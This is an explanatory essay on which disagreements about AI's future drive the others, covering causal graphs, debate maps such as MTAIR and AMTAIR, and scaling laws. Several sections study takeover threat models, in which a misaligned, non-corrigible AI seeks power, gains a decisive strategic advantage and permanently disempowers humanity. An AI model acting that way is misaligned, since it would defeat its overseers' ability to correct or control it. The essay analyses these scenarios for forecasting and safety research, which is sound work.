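# Which disagreements about AI's future are independent drivers and which are downstream consequences

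## What is a crux, and when is one independent of another?

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to outperform human experts within a few years and want governments to prepare at once. Others expect decades of gradual change, or think the danger is overblown, and worry more about clumsy laws. When people on these sides look for the source of their disagreement, they tend to name the same few uncertainties, commonly called cruxes.

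*Double crux*, an entry on the reasoning discussion site LessWrong, defines a person's crux as any fact that would change their conclusion if they came to believe differently about it. In its example, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other does not. Changing either person's belief about the crocodiles would change their mind about swimming, so this is a double crux, a crux for both. Many cruxes belong to only one side. If one person won't swim because of crocodiles and the other because of the cold, resolving whether there are crocodiles could change only the first person's mind.

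A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, uses the word more narrowly, for empirical questions whose answers produce different forecasts of when human-level AI arrives. The broad definition is more useful because the arrival date can itself be a crux, as it is for a legislator deciding whether to pass a law this year. Seven cruxes keep coming up in debates about AI strategy.

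- Scaling returns: how much capability improves for a given increase in computing power, data and model size.
- Timelines: when AI reaches some stated level of capability, such as doing science better than the best human scientists.
- Takeoff speed: how quickly capability rises after AI can do most of the work of AI research.
- Alignment difficulty: how much work it takes to make capable systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.
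- Regulation: what governments require or forbid, and how early they do it.
- Compute concentration: the degree to which a few firms or countries hold the computing power that advanced AI needs.
- Diffusion: how fast existing capabilities spread through the economy and its institutions.

Most people who work on the subject think that some answers to these seven cruxes make others more likely, so a few of the 128 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers deserve most of the attention. Hardly anyone thinks all 128 are equally likely, as they would be if the cruxes were independent and each had even odds. A driver is a crux that strongly influences other cruxes but is little influenced by them. A downstream variable is a crux whose answer is determined mostly by other cruxes on the list. Sorting the seven requires care with the phrase "depends on", because people use it for at least three different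 relations.

### Causes, clues and company

Takeoff speed plausibly depends on research returns, meaning how much AI software improves for a given increase in research effort. If AI systems take over the research, the same number of them will raise capability much faster if returns are high than if they are low. This dependence is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories on which, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E.

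The same entry discusses a barometer. A falling needle is an excellent reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down can't cause one, because air pressure produces both. Here one thing depends on another only in the sense that learning about one should change a rational estimate of the other. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, provides an AI example. It says that takeoff would probably be slower if full automation of AI research took until 2045 than if it happened sooner. The late date may simply be a sign that the research problems are hard, and hard problems would also slow later progress. Someone who learned the date would then have good reason to revise their estimate of takeoff speed, even if the date itself had no effect on it.

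Opinions can also be related because the same people tend to hold them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that developers should build advanced AI sooner. Some of these links are close to logical, since a tool without goals has no motive to resist being turned off. But wanting to build AI sooner is a preference, which no forecast entails. Profession and reading may explain some of the clustering. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated,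 and the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the clusters may partly reflect who chose to respond. Even a perfect survey of this kind could not establish that one future event causes another, because it only describes the people who hold the opinions.

### Common causes, mediators and loops

The standard way to distinguish these relations is with a causal graph. In the conventions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X makes some difference to Y by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. A variable is exogenous if its value comes from outside the graph and endogenous if its value comes from variables inside it, and a driver is near the exogenous end.

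Air pressure in the barometer story is a common cause. Scaling returns might be one in the AI debate. If bigger training runs keep producing better AI, advanced AI arrives earlier. The runs also become so expensive that only a few firms can afford them, and computing power concentrates. Early arrival and concentration would then occur together even if neither caused the other. In that case, someone who already knew the scaling returns would learn nothing about one from the other. Philosophers say that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

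A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Suppose high research returns produce a fast takeoff, which leaves legislatures too little time to act before the most capable systems exist. Research returns then affect regulation only through takeoff speed, which is the mediator. Whether a link counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph also includes public alarm between takeoff and legislation, takeoff becomes an indirect cause too.

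Feedback loops are harder to draw because the usual causal graph does not allow a variable to be its own ancestor. AI systems that help with AI research, for example, raise the capability of their successors, which then help more. Sarma and colleagues describe another loop, in which optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may hasten the thing forecast. Gordon Moore thought something similar had happened with his law about the growth of chips, which the industry adopted as a schedule. A graph can represent such loops if its variables are dated, so that capability in one year affects the speed of research in the next, which affects capability the year after. The question of which variable is the driver then has a separate answer for each starting date.

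### Three tests for a driver

A variable that drives others must take its value before they do. This test can rule out candidates, but passing it doesn't show that a variable is a driver, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The test depends on when the value settles, which may be long before anyone learns it. Research returns, for example, could be a stable fact about the world for years before somebody measures them well.

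The intervention test is whether setting one variable from outside changes the others. The change must be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "surgical", meaning that it affects the others only through the variable being set. A drug trial without a placebo fails this condition because receiving treatment may help patients even if the drug does nothing. A government that closed half the world's data centres to slow takeoff would also fail it, because the closures would change compute concentration too, and nobody could attribute what followed to takeoff alone. The change must also not depend on other causes of the outcome. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before setting a barometer needle, the needle will still predict storms without causing them. Similarly, if a legislature tightens its rules after seeing an alarming new model, what follows may be due to the model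 rather than the rules. Nobody can run the experiment for most of the seven cruxes, so the test becomes a disciplined thought experiment, helped by models and by the occasional event that shocks one variable and leaves the rest alone.

One test of whether a disagreement is independent is whether people who agreed on everything upstream would still have it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to apply a version of this test to interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models extracted each guest's chain of reasoning about AI, and the chains of optimists were compared with those of pessimists. Where two chains made incompatible claims, the models judged whether the clash was a root or a derivative one, which would disappear if the two sides reconciled its root. On existential risk, they found 19,499 clashes and classed 12,761 of them,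 about two thirds, as roots. The total overstates the number of distinct disagreements, because it comes from pairing 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, and the same few claims recur in many pairs.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Their disagreement came down to three root questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether an ecosystem of well-behaved AIs could make catastrophic failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures catching up with new threats applies to failures that allow no second try. Four further disagreements all followed from the first question. This is the structure the test looks for, but it describes only the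 arguments people give. A question could be a root in LeCun and Yampolskiy's debate even if its answer depends on other facts about the world, because neither of them has traced it back further.

The tests can also give different results for the same variable. The intervention test checks whether changing a variable changes others, while timing and leftover disagreement help show whether something else has already fixed its value. Regulation passes the intervention test, because a government could forbid large training runs tomorrow and change most of the list. But if governments in practice only do what events force them to do, regulation is not a driver.

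### A chain with invented numbers

The difference between observing a variable and setting it is easiest to see with numbers. In this made-up example, research returns affect takeoff speed, which affects when regulation comes. Research returns are high with probability 0.5. Takeoff is fast with probability 0.8 if returns are high and 0.2 if they are low. Regulation comes late with probability 0.7 after a fast takeoff and 0.3 after a slow one. In a hundred imaginary worlds that match these probabilities, the outcomes are as follows.

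| Research returns | Takeoff | Late regulation | Earlier regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fast | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| High | Slow | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Low | Fast | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Low | Slow | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Now suppose an observer sees a fast takeoff. Fifty of the worlds contain one, and in forty of those research returns are high, so the probability of high returns rises from 0.5 to 0.8:

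P(high | fast) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose instead that thieves publish a vastly better system than any laboratory had, and takeoff becomes fast whatever research returns happen to be. The speed is the same, but this time it is no evidence about returns, because returns had no hand in it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an imposed value with the word "do":

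P(high | do(fast)) = 0.5

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that intervening on a variable breaks the arrows that point into it on the graph and leaves the arrows that point out of it intact. So the probability of late regulation is 0.7 after the theft, the same as after an ordinary fast takeoff. Observing late regulation raises the probability that takeoff was fast from 0.5 to 0.7, but forcing regulation to be late would leave it at 0.5.

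The table also shows that takeoff speed is the mediator between research returns and regulation. If a forecaster doesn't know how fast takeoff was, research returns help predict regulation, which comes late in 31 of the 50 high-return worlds (62%) and 19 of the 50 low-return worlds (38%). Once the forecaster knows the takeoff speed, research returns add no further information. Among the fast-takeoff worlds, for example, regulation is late in 28 of the 40 with high returns and 7 of the 10 with low returns, which is 70% in both cases. Research returns still matter to regulation, because lowering them would make late regulation less likely.

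The same hundred worlds fit a reversed chain equally well, in which late regulation causes fast takeoff and fast takeoff raises research returns. They also fit a graph in which takeoff causes the other two. Choosing between these two graphs and the original chain requires evidence from outside the table, such as the order in which the variables settle or the result of an intervention. This limit applies to every attempt to infer causes from forecasts or surveys, and the arrows in published diagrams of the AI debate need the same kind of evidence.

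### Independence comes in degrees

Two variables are strictly independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Few pairs of cruxes will pass that test, but failing it may not matter much. If the invented odds of a fast takeoff change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.55 and 0.45, research returns still affect takeoff. But late regulation now has probability 0.52 when returns are high and 0.48 when they are low, so a forecaster could treat research returns and late regulation as separate questions without much harm. Measures of how informative one question is about another give a scale on which strict independence is zero.

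The number of drivers also depends on how people divide up the subject. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on drawing out experts' reasoning with linked probability questions, describes two hypothetical forecasters. One has a general notion of institutional competence, which makes two questions about governments nearly redundant. The other, who could be reasoning just as well, thinks about each crisis separately and finds both questions essential.

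Definitions can create dependence where there is no causation. The date of superintelligence is the date of human-level AI plus the length of the takeoff, so it will correlate with takeoff speed. Takeoff and diffusion may also overlap by definition. Sarma and colleagues treat them as separate questions and point out that rapid progress inside laboratories could go with slow change outside, or the reverse, though how tightly the two are coupled is disputed. That separation works if takeoff means the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Because this definition is based on economic output, it already includes diffusion, and asking whether the two are independent makes little sense.

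## Do existing maps of the AI debate show causes?

Since 2019 several researchers have tried to map the AI debate by listing the disputed questions and working out which bear on which. Some of their maps are diagrams of boxes and arrows, while others are tables or chains of probabilities. Although the diagrams look like causal graphs, it would mostly be a mistake to treat the boxes where the arrows start as drivers and the boxes where they end as downstream variables, and the people who drew the diagrams warned against it.

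### Arrows that carry evidence

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of fifteen hypotheses on which AI safety researchers disagreed. Three of them are that today's machine learning methods can scale up to human-level AI, that capability will jump suddenly on the way there, and that the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows connect the hypotheses to one another, to research approaches and to disaster scenarios.

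The arrows in Cottier and Shah's map stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations". A researcher who plans to build safe AI by scaling up current methods should believe that those methods can reach human level. Cottier and Shah point out that the influence also runs the other way, because each workable plan someone thinks of is further evidence that the methods will reach human level. But thinking of a plan changes only the estimate of how far the methods scale, not how far they actually scale.

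Missing arrows are a bigger problem for anyone looking for independent cruxes. In a causal graph, leaving out an arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. When a reader asked about the arrows leading from goal-directed AI, one of the authors could no longer say for certain why a particular arrow was there. Another link the reader had expected was left out because it was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weak links is a sensible way to keep a diagram readable, but it means two boxes without an arrow between them may still be connected.

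The diagram also covers only a small part of the debate. Cottier and Shah chose ideas closely connected to AI systems working against people, and left out premises that safety researchers already shared. Of the seven cruxes, scaling returns, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty have close counterparts among the diagram's fifteen hypotheses, but none of the hypotheses is about arrival dates, regulation or who holds computing power. Another reader noticed that non-technical factors were missing, including how cautious AI researchers will be, which could affect the technical risks.

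### From computer chips to catastrophe

A team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander expanded the diagram into a much larger model, which it published in stages in 2021. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map based on a literature review and conversations with experts, and built in software that can also hold probabilities. Most boxes in the top-level diagram open into sub-models. The inputs include hardware progress, advances in AI methods, and competition between developers. The outputs are two kinds of failure. In one, a misaligned AI or a group that controls one overpowers everyone else. In the other, people gradually lose control to many systems, none of which dominates.

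In one path through the model, better chips make human-level AI feasible sooner. They can also make takeoff more abrupt, because the first such system's capability can rise quickly if plenty of spare computing power exists when it starts working. An abrupt takeoff leaves people less time to notice dangerous behaviour and fix it. The team expects that people can deal with problems as they arise if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. If it isn't corrigible and nobody managed to align it in advance, a fast takeoff makes a misaligned AI more likely.

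For the first kind of failure, the leading project must also gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to neutralise any opposition. Takeoff speed matters here too, because faster growth widens the leader's gap over its rivals. The team considers a peaceful version in which a project outgrows the rest of the world economy. In an invented example, a project that starts with a thousandth of world output must double about ten times relative to everyone else to pass half, since ten doublings multiply its relative size by 1,024. It would need a ten-year head start if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month.

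In this model, takeoff speed is therefore a common cause of the AI being misaligned and of its project coming to dominate, both of which must happen for a misaligned AI to take over.

Most of this path makes sense as a causal story, but the team says that the map as a whole is "not a causal model per se". An arrow from one box to another means that information about the first changes the estimate of the second. Some arrows also represent causes, but the team included those because they help with estimation. The clearest example of a link that isn't causal comes from a box for analogies, such as comparisons between AI and human evolution. Evidence about how quickly human intelligence evolved may reasonably change a forecast of AI takeoff, and the map links the two. But human evolution doesn't affect how fast an AI improves, so the box is an input to MTAIR without being a driver of takeoff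 speed.

### What a map without loops leaves out

Like the usual causal graph, MTAIR allows no feedback loops. This rule lets software calculate each box from the boxes before it, but the team had to cut any loop somewhere. For AI that speeds up AI research, they replaced the loop with a single question about whether feedback between AI capabilities and further progress will lead to explosive growth. A single answer doesn't show the steps at which the loop might speed up or stall.

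Competition between developers is harder to map. A race could bring advanced AI forward, and signs that advanced AI is close could intensify the race. MTAIR treats the race as an input, so it includes only the first effect. Similarly, laws and institutions in the model may stop a leading project from amassing power. A project's growing power could also prompt new laws, but the map cannot show that effect.

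*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why such returns could matter. Serious AI failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which would change how developers build the next systems. Nuclear accidents had a similar effect on nuclear power in the United States. These corrections could keep a series of worsening failures from ending in catastrophe, but they may come too late if capability rises too quickly. Dated variables could represent this, but MTAIR's treatment of failure has none, and MTAIR acknowledges ignoring the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

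For the same reason, the map can't help readers decide whether regulation shapes AI or is a response to it. Anyone who draws an acyclic diagram without dates has to choose one direction of influence before looking at any evidence.

### Three cruxes and four positions

Sarma and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing no arrows. In their RAND review, they attribute disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive to three cruxes: takeoff, diffusion and what they call capability (whether scaling up existing methods will be enough). They use these cruxes to explain three archetypes of opinion, one of which they split in two.

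| Position | Existing methods | Diffusion | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Sufficient with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | AI-driven research shortens it | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Need targeted innovations | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Face fundamental limits | No view given | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
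| Economic sceptic | May advance quickly | Slow | May have little effect outside laboratories | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

Three independent cruxes with two answers each would give eight combinations, but the table has four positions. The answers in each row are connected for reasons that a plain list leaves out. The most sceptical people think it too early to ask about takeoff because they have already answered no to the capability question. Some critics also doubt that current systems could invent the methods that would replace them. If they are right, automating AI research with those systems would not lead to a rapid takeoff either, and one fact about existing methods would answer much of both questions.

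The review argues most carefully for separating takeoff from diffusion, since either could be fast while the other is slow. For example, liability rules, a shortage of robots or public opposition could hold back the use of rapidly improving AI. These scenarios show that an answer to one question doesn't settle the other, but they don't show that the two are independent, because fast takeoff could still make fast diffusion more likely. Sarma and colleagues also report the argument that very capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption, in which case takeoff would be a cause of diffusion. Their evidence on the other side includes Danish data showing little effect on the labour market up to early 2024, but AI at that time was far too weak to test the argument.

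The three cruxes are meant to explain the arrival date. They leave out alignment difficulty and compute concentration, and they include regulation only as something that slows diffusion. These choices suit a review of forecasts, but a government that banned large training runs would slow capability gains as well as diffusion.

The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the review, using outlines and conceptual direction from the lead researcher. The human team checked and revised the drafts, and caught errors that included citations of papers that did not exist. It is unclear from the disclosure whether a person or a model first divided the subject into three. Either way, the review synthesizes published arguments, so it will tend to reproduce the divisions already in the literature. Its resemblance to earlier maps is therefore weak evidence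 that those divisions are right.

*The Crux List*, a blog post about whether people will lose control of AI, instead contains a very long series of questions, from how hard robotics will be to how long people would be willing to shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI. Its author concludes that there is "no compact central disagreement" and that the many smaller ones interact in complex ways, but the post doesn't work out those interactions. It shows how much a short list leaves out, though it is longer partly because the causes of a catastrophe involve many more questions than the date of an invention.

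### Multiplying along a chain

Carlsmith divides the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | All so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at powerful tasks becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
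| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

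Carlsmith put the total probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to over 10% in May 2022. He had already called the numbers unstable because putting low and high estimates into the chain gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

The multiplication doesn't assume that the premises are independent. It follows a general rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

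The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for any three events in any order, whether or not one causes another. Carlsmith could have started from the last premise and worked backwards, using different conditional probabilities, and reached the same total. So the order of the premises makes the argument easier to follow but isn't evidence of which premises drive which. Takeoff speed isn't a premise, but Carlsmith thinks a rapid rise in capability would leave less time to correct failures, which affects the fourth and fifth premises.

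The trouble starts when someone estimates each crux separately and then multiplies. Suppose a catastrophe requires three cruxes to turn out badly, and each has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Now suppose the three share a common cause, such as a fast takeoff, which is present in half of all possible worlds. Where it is present, each crux turns out badly with probability 0.8, and where it is absent, with probability 0.2. Within each half the cruxes are independent. Each still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability that all three turn out badly is now more than twice as high:

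0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

The chance that all three turn out well also rises from 0.125 to 0.26, and the chance of a mixed outcome falls from 0.75 to 0.48. A forecaster who overlooks the common cause will therefore overestimate the chance of a mixed outcome and underestimate the chance that all three turn out the same way.

A chain like Carlsmith's gives the right answer if the person filling it in updates fully at each step. Learning that the first crux turned out badly raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the second crux to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Learning that the second also turned out badly raises the third to about 0.76. The product of 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 is 0.26, the correct probability that all three turn out badly. But it is hard to reason as if one knew something one doubts, and Carlsmith warns that people may treat premises as less correlated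 than they are. Someone who raised the second and third figures only to 0.55 and 0.6 would get 0.165.

As a partial check, he also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again come to about 5%. He wrote it with the longer version in mind and tried to keep the two consistent, so the agreement isn't very reassuring.

Ignoring a link can also make a risk look too high. If AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might respond with bans that made a complete loss of control less likely. The two events would then be negatively correlated, and multiplying their separate probabilities would overstate the chance that both happen.

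Even a perfectly estimated chain can't show what an intervention would do. In the example with a common cause, observing that the first crux turned out badly raises the probability that the second does too to 0.68, but forcing the first to turn out badly would leave that probability at 0.5.

### Letting a language model draw the map

Drawing a map by hand takes a long time, so Meyer (2025) set out to automate the work of MTAIR with a system called AMTAIR, described in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics. A language model reads a text and lists its main claims and which influence which. The system then generates questions about the probabilities that the network needs, and the language model answers them from the text. Where the author gives no number, the language model has to infer one from words such as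 "likely". A claim with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations, so the number of questions grows quickly. The system generated over a hundred questions for Carlsmith's argument.

AMTAIR instructs the language model to recover the writer's own causal model, so an arrow in AMTAIR means that the writer seems to believe one thing influences another. This is closer to a causal claim than an arrow in MTAIR, but it is the writer's claim, and even a perfect extraction would reproduce any mistakes in the writer's argument.

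There is little evidence about how accurately AMTAIR maps papers. Two people with experience in formal logic independently mapped another paper, on how existing and near-term AI might add to existential risk. They agreed almost completely on its main causal structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. Meyer reports that the system's maps broadly matched human ones, but left a systematic comparison for later. The thesis's figure of 70–80% accuracy is a guess at what would make the system useful, not a measurement. In the discussion chapter, Meyer describes how one might attack the system with contradictory or misleading texts, but reports no such attack.

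Carlsmith's report should have been an easy case, since it already states its premises, their order and their probabilities. But the excerpt that Meyer prints from the extracted network contains inconsistent probabilities. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. Catastrophe should then have a probability of about 19.8%, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% figure is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. Disempowerment is the fifth premise, and the product of the first five is 5.4%. The 20.8% was probably attached to the wrong claim. A simple consistency check would catch this error, but not a wrong number that was consistent with the others.

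More difficult texts leave connections unstated. Meyer gives the example of a sentence saying that alignment may be achievable but economic incentives work against it. The system might extract the claims about alignment and incentives but miss the link between them. Hidden common causes are a similar problem. Meyer suggests adding a box for them, such as "AI research culture", which might influence both capabilities progress and safety investment. However, someone has to suspect a common cause before they can add it.

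The thesis also shows how one might use an extracted map to assess a policy. In its example, mandatory safety certification cuts the probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. This calculation treats the arrows in the map as real causes. If competition between firms both drives unsafe deployment and weakens the certifiers, the policy would achieve less than the map predicts, and the map would not show the shortfall.

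### What would test an arrow

The maps help people locate their disagreements. Two people whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ tenfold can go through Carlsmith's premises and may find that most of the gap comes from one premise. Two people who both expect a fast takeoff might discover, using MTAIR, that they disagree about whether AI will accept correction. A map also gives critics something specific to object to, as the comments on Cottier and Shah's diagram show.

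The maps are much weaker evidence about which cruxes are drivers. They can't confirm one another because they aren't independent. MTAIR grew out of Cottier and Shah's diagram and had Cottier on its team, and AMTAIR is an attempt to automate MTAIR. A more informative test would be to have separate teams map the debate from scratch and compare their arrows. The two people who mapped the same paper for Meyer came closest to this, but they were reading one argument, so their agreement shows only that its structure was clear.

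Conditional forecasts could test whether a map at least matches what experts believe. If hardware affects misalignment only through takeoff speed, experts who are told to assume a particular takeoff speed should not change their estimates of misalignment when they hear news about hardware. If they do, the map is missing an arrow or a common cause. None of the mapping projects has reported such a test, and none has checked its arrows against events. That would require finding a shock to one variable, such as a sudden restriction on chip exports, and seeing whether the variables downstream of it changed while the others did not.

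## Are returns to scaling an independent driver?

People who say that scaling will soon stop working can mean two different things. Some think that bigger training runs will stop producing much better AI. Others think that companies will run short of money, chips or electricity for bigger runs. The technical question is how capability responds to more computing power (compute), data and training, and the economic question is how fast those inputs grow. The questions need separate answers because nervous investors could cause companies to cut next year's chip budgets, but they can't change how much a model learns from a given dataset.

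### What a scaling law describes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the result in 2022, using this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

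N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents by training many models of different sizes. The rest of the loss is reducible, but one part shrinks only when the model grows and the other only when the dataset does. A company that ran out of text therefore couldn't get its loss below E + B/D^β, however large it made its model.

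Training compute is roughly proportional to model size (N) times dataset size (D), so developers have to decide how to divide it between the two. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model faster than the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

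With a good balance between the two, reducible loss falls roughly as a power of compute. If that power were −0.05, ten times the compute would multiply reducible loss by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left, and halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute. Progress of this kind looks steady on a chart, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

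How long the million-fold increase takes depends on economics, not on the scaling law. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the increase would take under nine years. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the increase would take about fifteen years.

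### Why falling loss doesn't settle what AI can do

Loss is an average over a whole body of text, and the formula has no separate term for skills such as algebra or running a business. A 1% drop in loss might come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better predictions on some rare and valuable kind of text.

Smooth gains can also look abrupt. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. With 80% accuracy on each step, it finishes the task 11% of the time. That rises to 35% of the time at 90% accuracy and 90% of the time at 99% accuracy. Someone who counted only finished tasks might report that an ability had appeared suddenly. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 study which argued that many "emergent abilities" look sudden for this reason. The jumps disappeared when researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead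 of marking each answer right or wrong. But customers usually pay for finished tasks, so the jumps can matter commercially even if they come from the scoring.

Sarma and colleagues also separate two questions that people tend to merge when arguing about scaling: whether the trend will continue, and whether it leads to general intelligence. People on both sides expect test scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. The review suggests looking for the answer in training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Even a perfect forecast of loss in 2030 would leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

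### Returns to trial and error

After learning to predict text, current models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The compute used for this stage has grown fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much as its predecessor, o1.

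Khatri and colleagues set out to learn whether the results of this stage are as predictable as loss. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested them on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. For a given model and dataset, the share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is compute and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 75% of the gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

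In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip), and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that training methods have different ceilings. Some changes only brought a model to its ceiling sooner, but using higher numerical precision in one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Methods that looked better in small experiments could turn out worse in large ones, so a laboratory with a small budget may misjudge its prospects.

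*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both fit the data almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. But a doubling is small compared with the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, and the two laws differ greatly over larger increases because only the S-curve has a ceiling. So developers can forecast the rest of a run fairly well, but such fits are weak evidence about where the gains will end.

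Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length before answering. That made inference-time scaling more useful, which uses more compute after training to let a model think longer or try a problem more times. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This helps much less if nobody can tell which attempt was right, so these returns should be highest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

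Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is good evidence that progress did not stall, but weaker evidence about technical returns, because the yearly rate also depends on how fast inputs grew, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

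Inference-time scaling also ties capability more closely to money, because the developer pays again for every answer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta telling investors that its personal agent, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until its cost falls, a capability may be too expensive for most customers to use.

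### Can money bend the curve?

If a government banned training runs larger than today's largest, nobody would find out what larger runs could do, but the ban wouldn't change what they could do. Doubling every company's budget would move developers further along the scaling curve without changing its shape. On this view, the technical part of the crux is close to an ideal driver, because its value is a fact about mathematics and data that neither policy nor money can alter.

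The obvious objection is that each scaling curve describes a particular method, and people pay to find better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues showed developers how to get a lower loss from the same compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out which training choices matter. What companies spend on research this year, including some spending on AI that helps with the research, can improve the curve developers face next year.

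Forecasters usually measure such improvements in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, it triples effective compute, and a company that also had five times as many chips would have fifteen times as much. This works well for methods that reach the same result with less compute, but not for methods that raise the maximum achievable result. If one method levels off at a success rate of 0.52, no amount of compute will take it to 0.61, so the advantage of a method that reaches 0.61 can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

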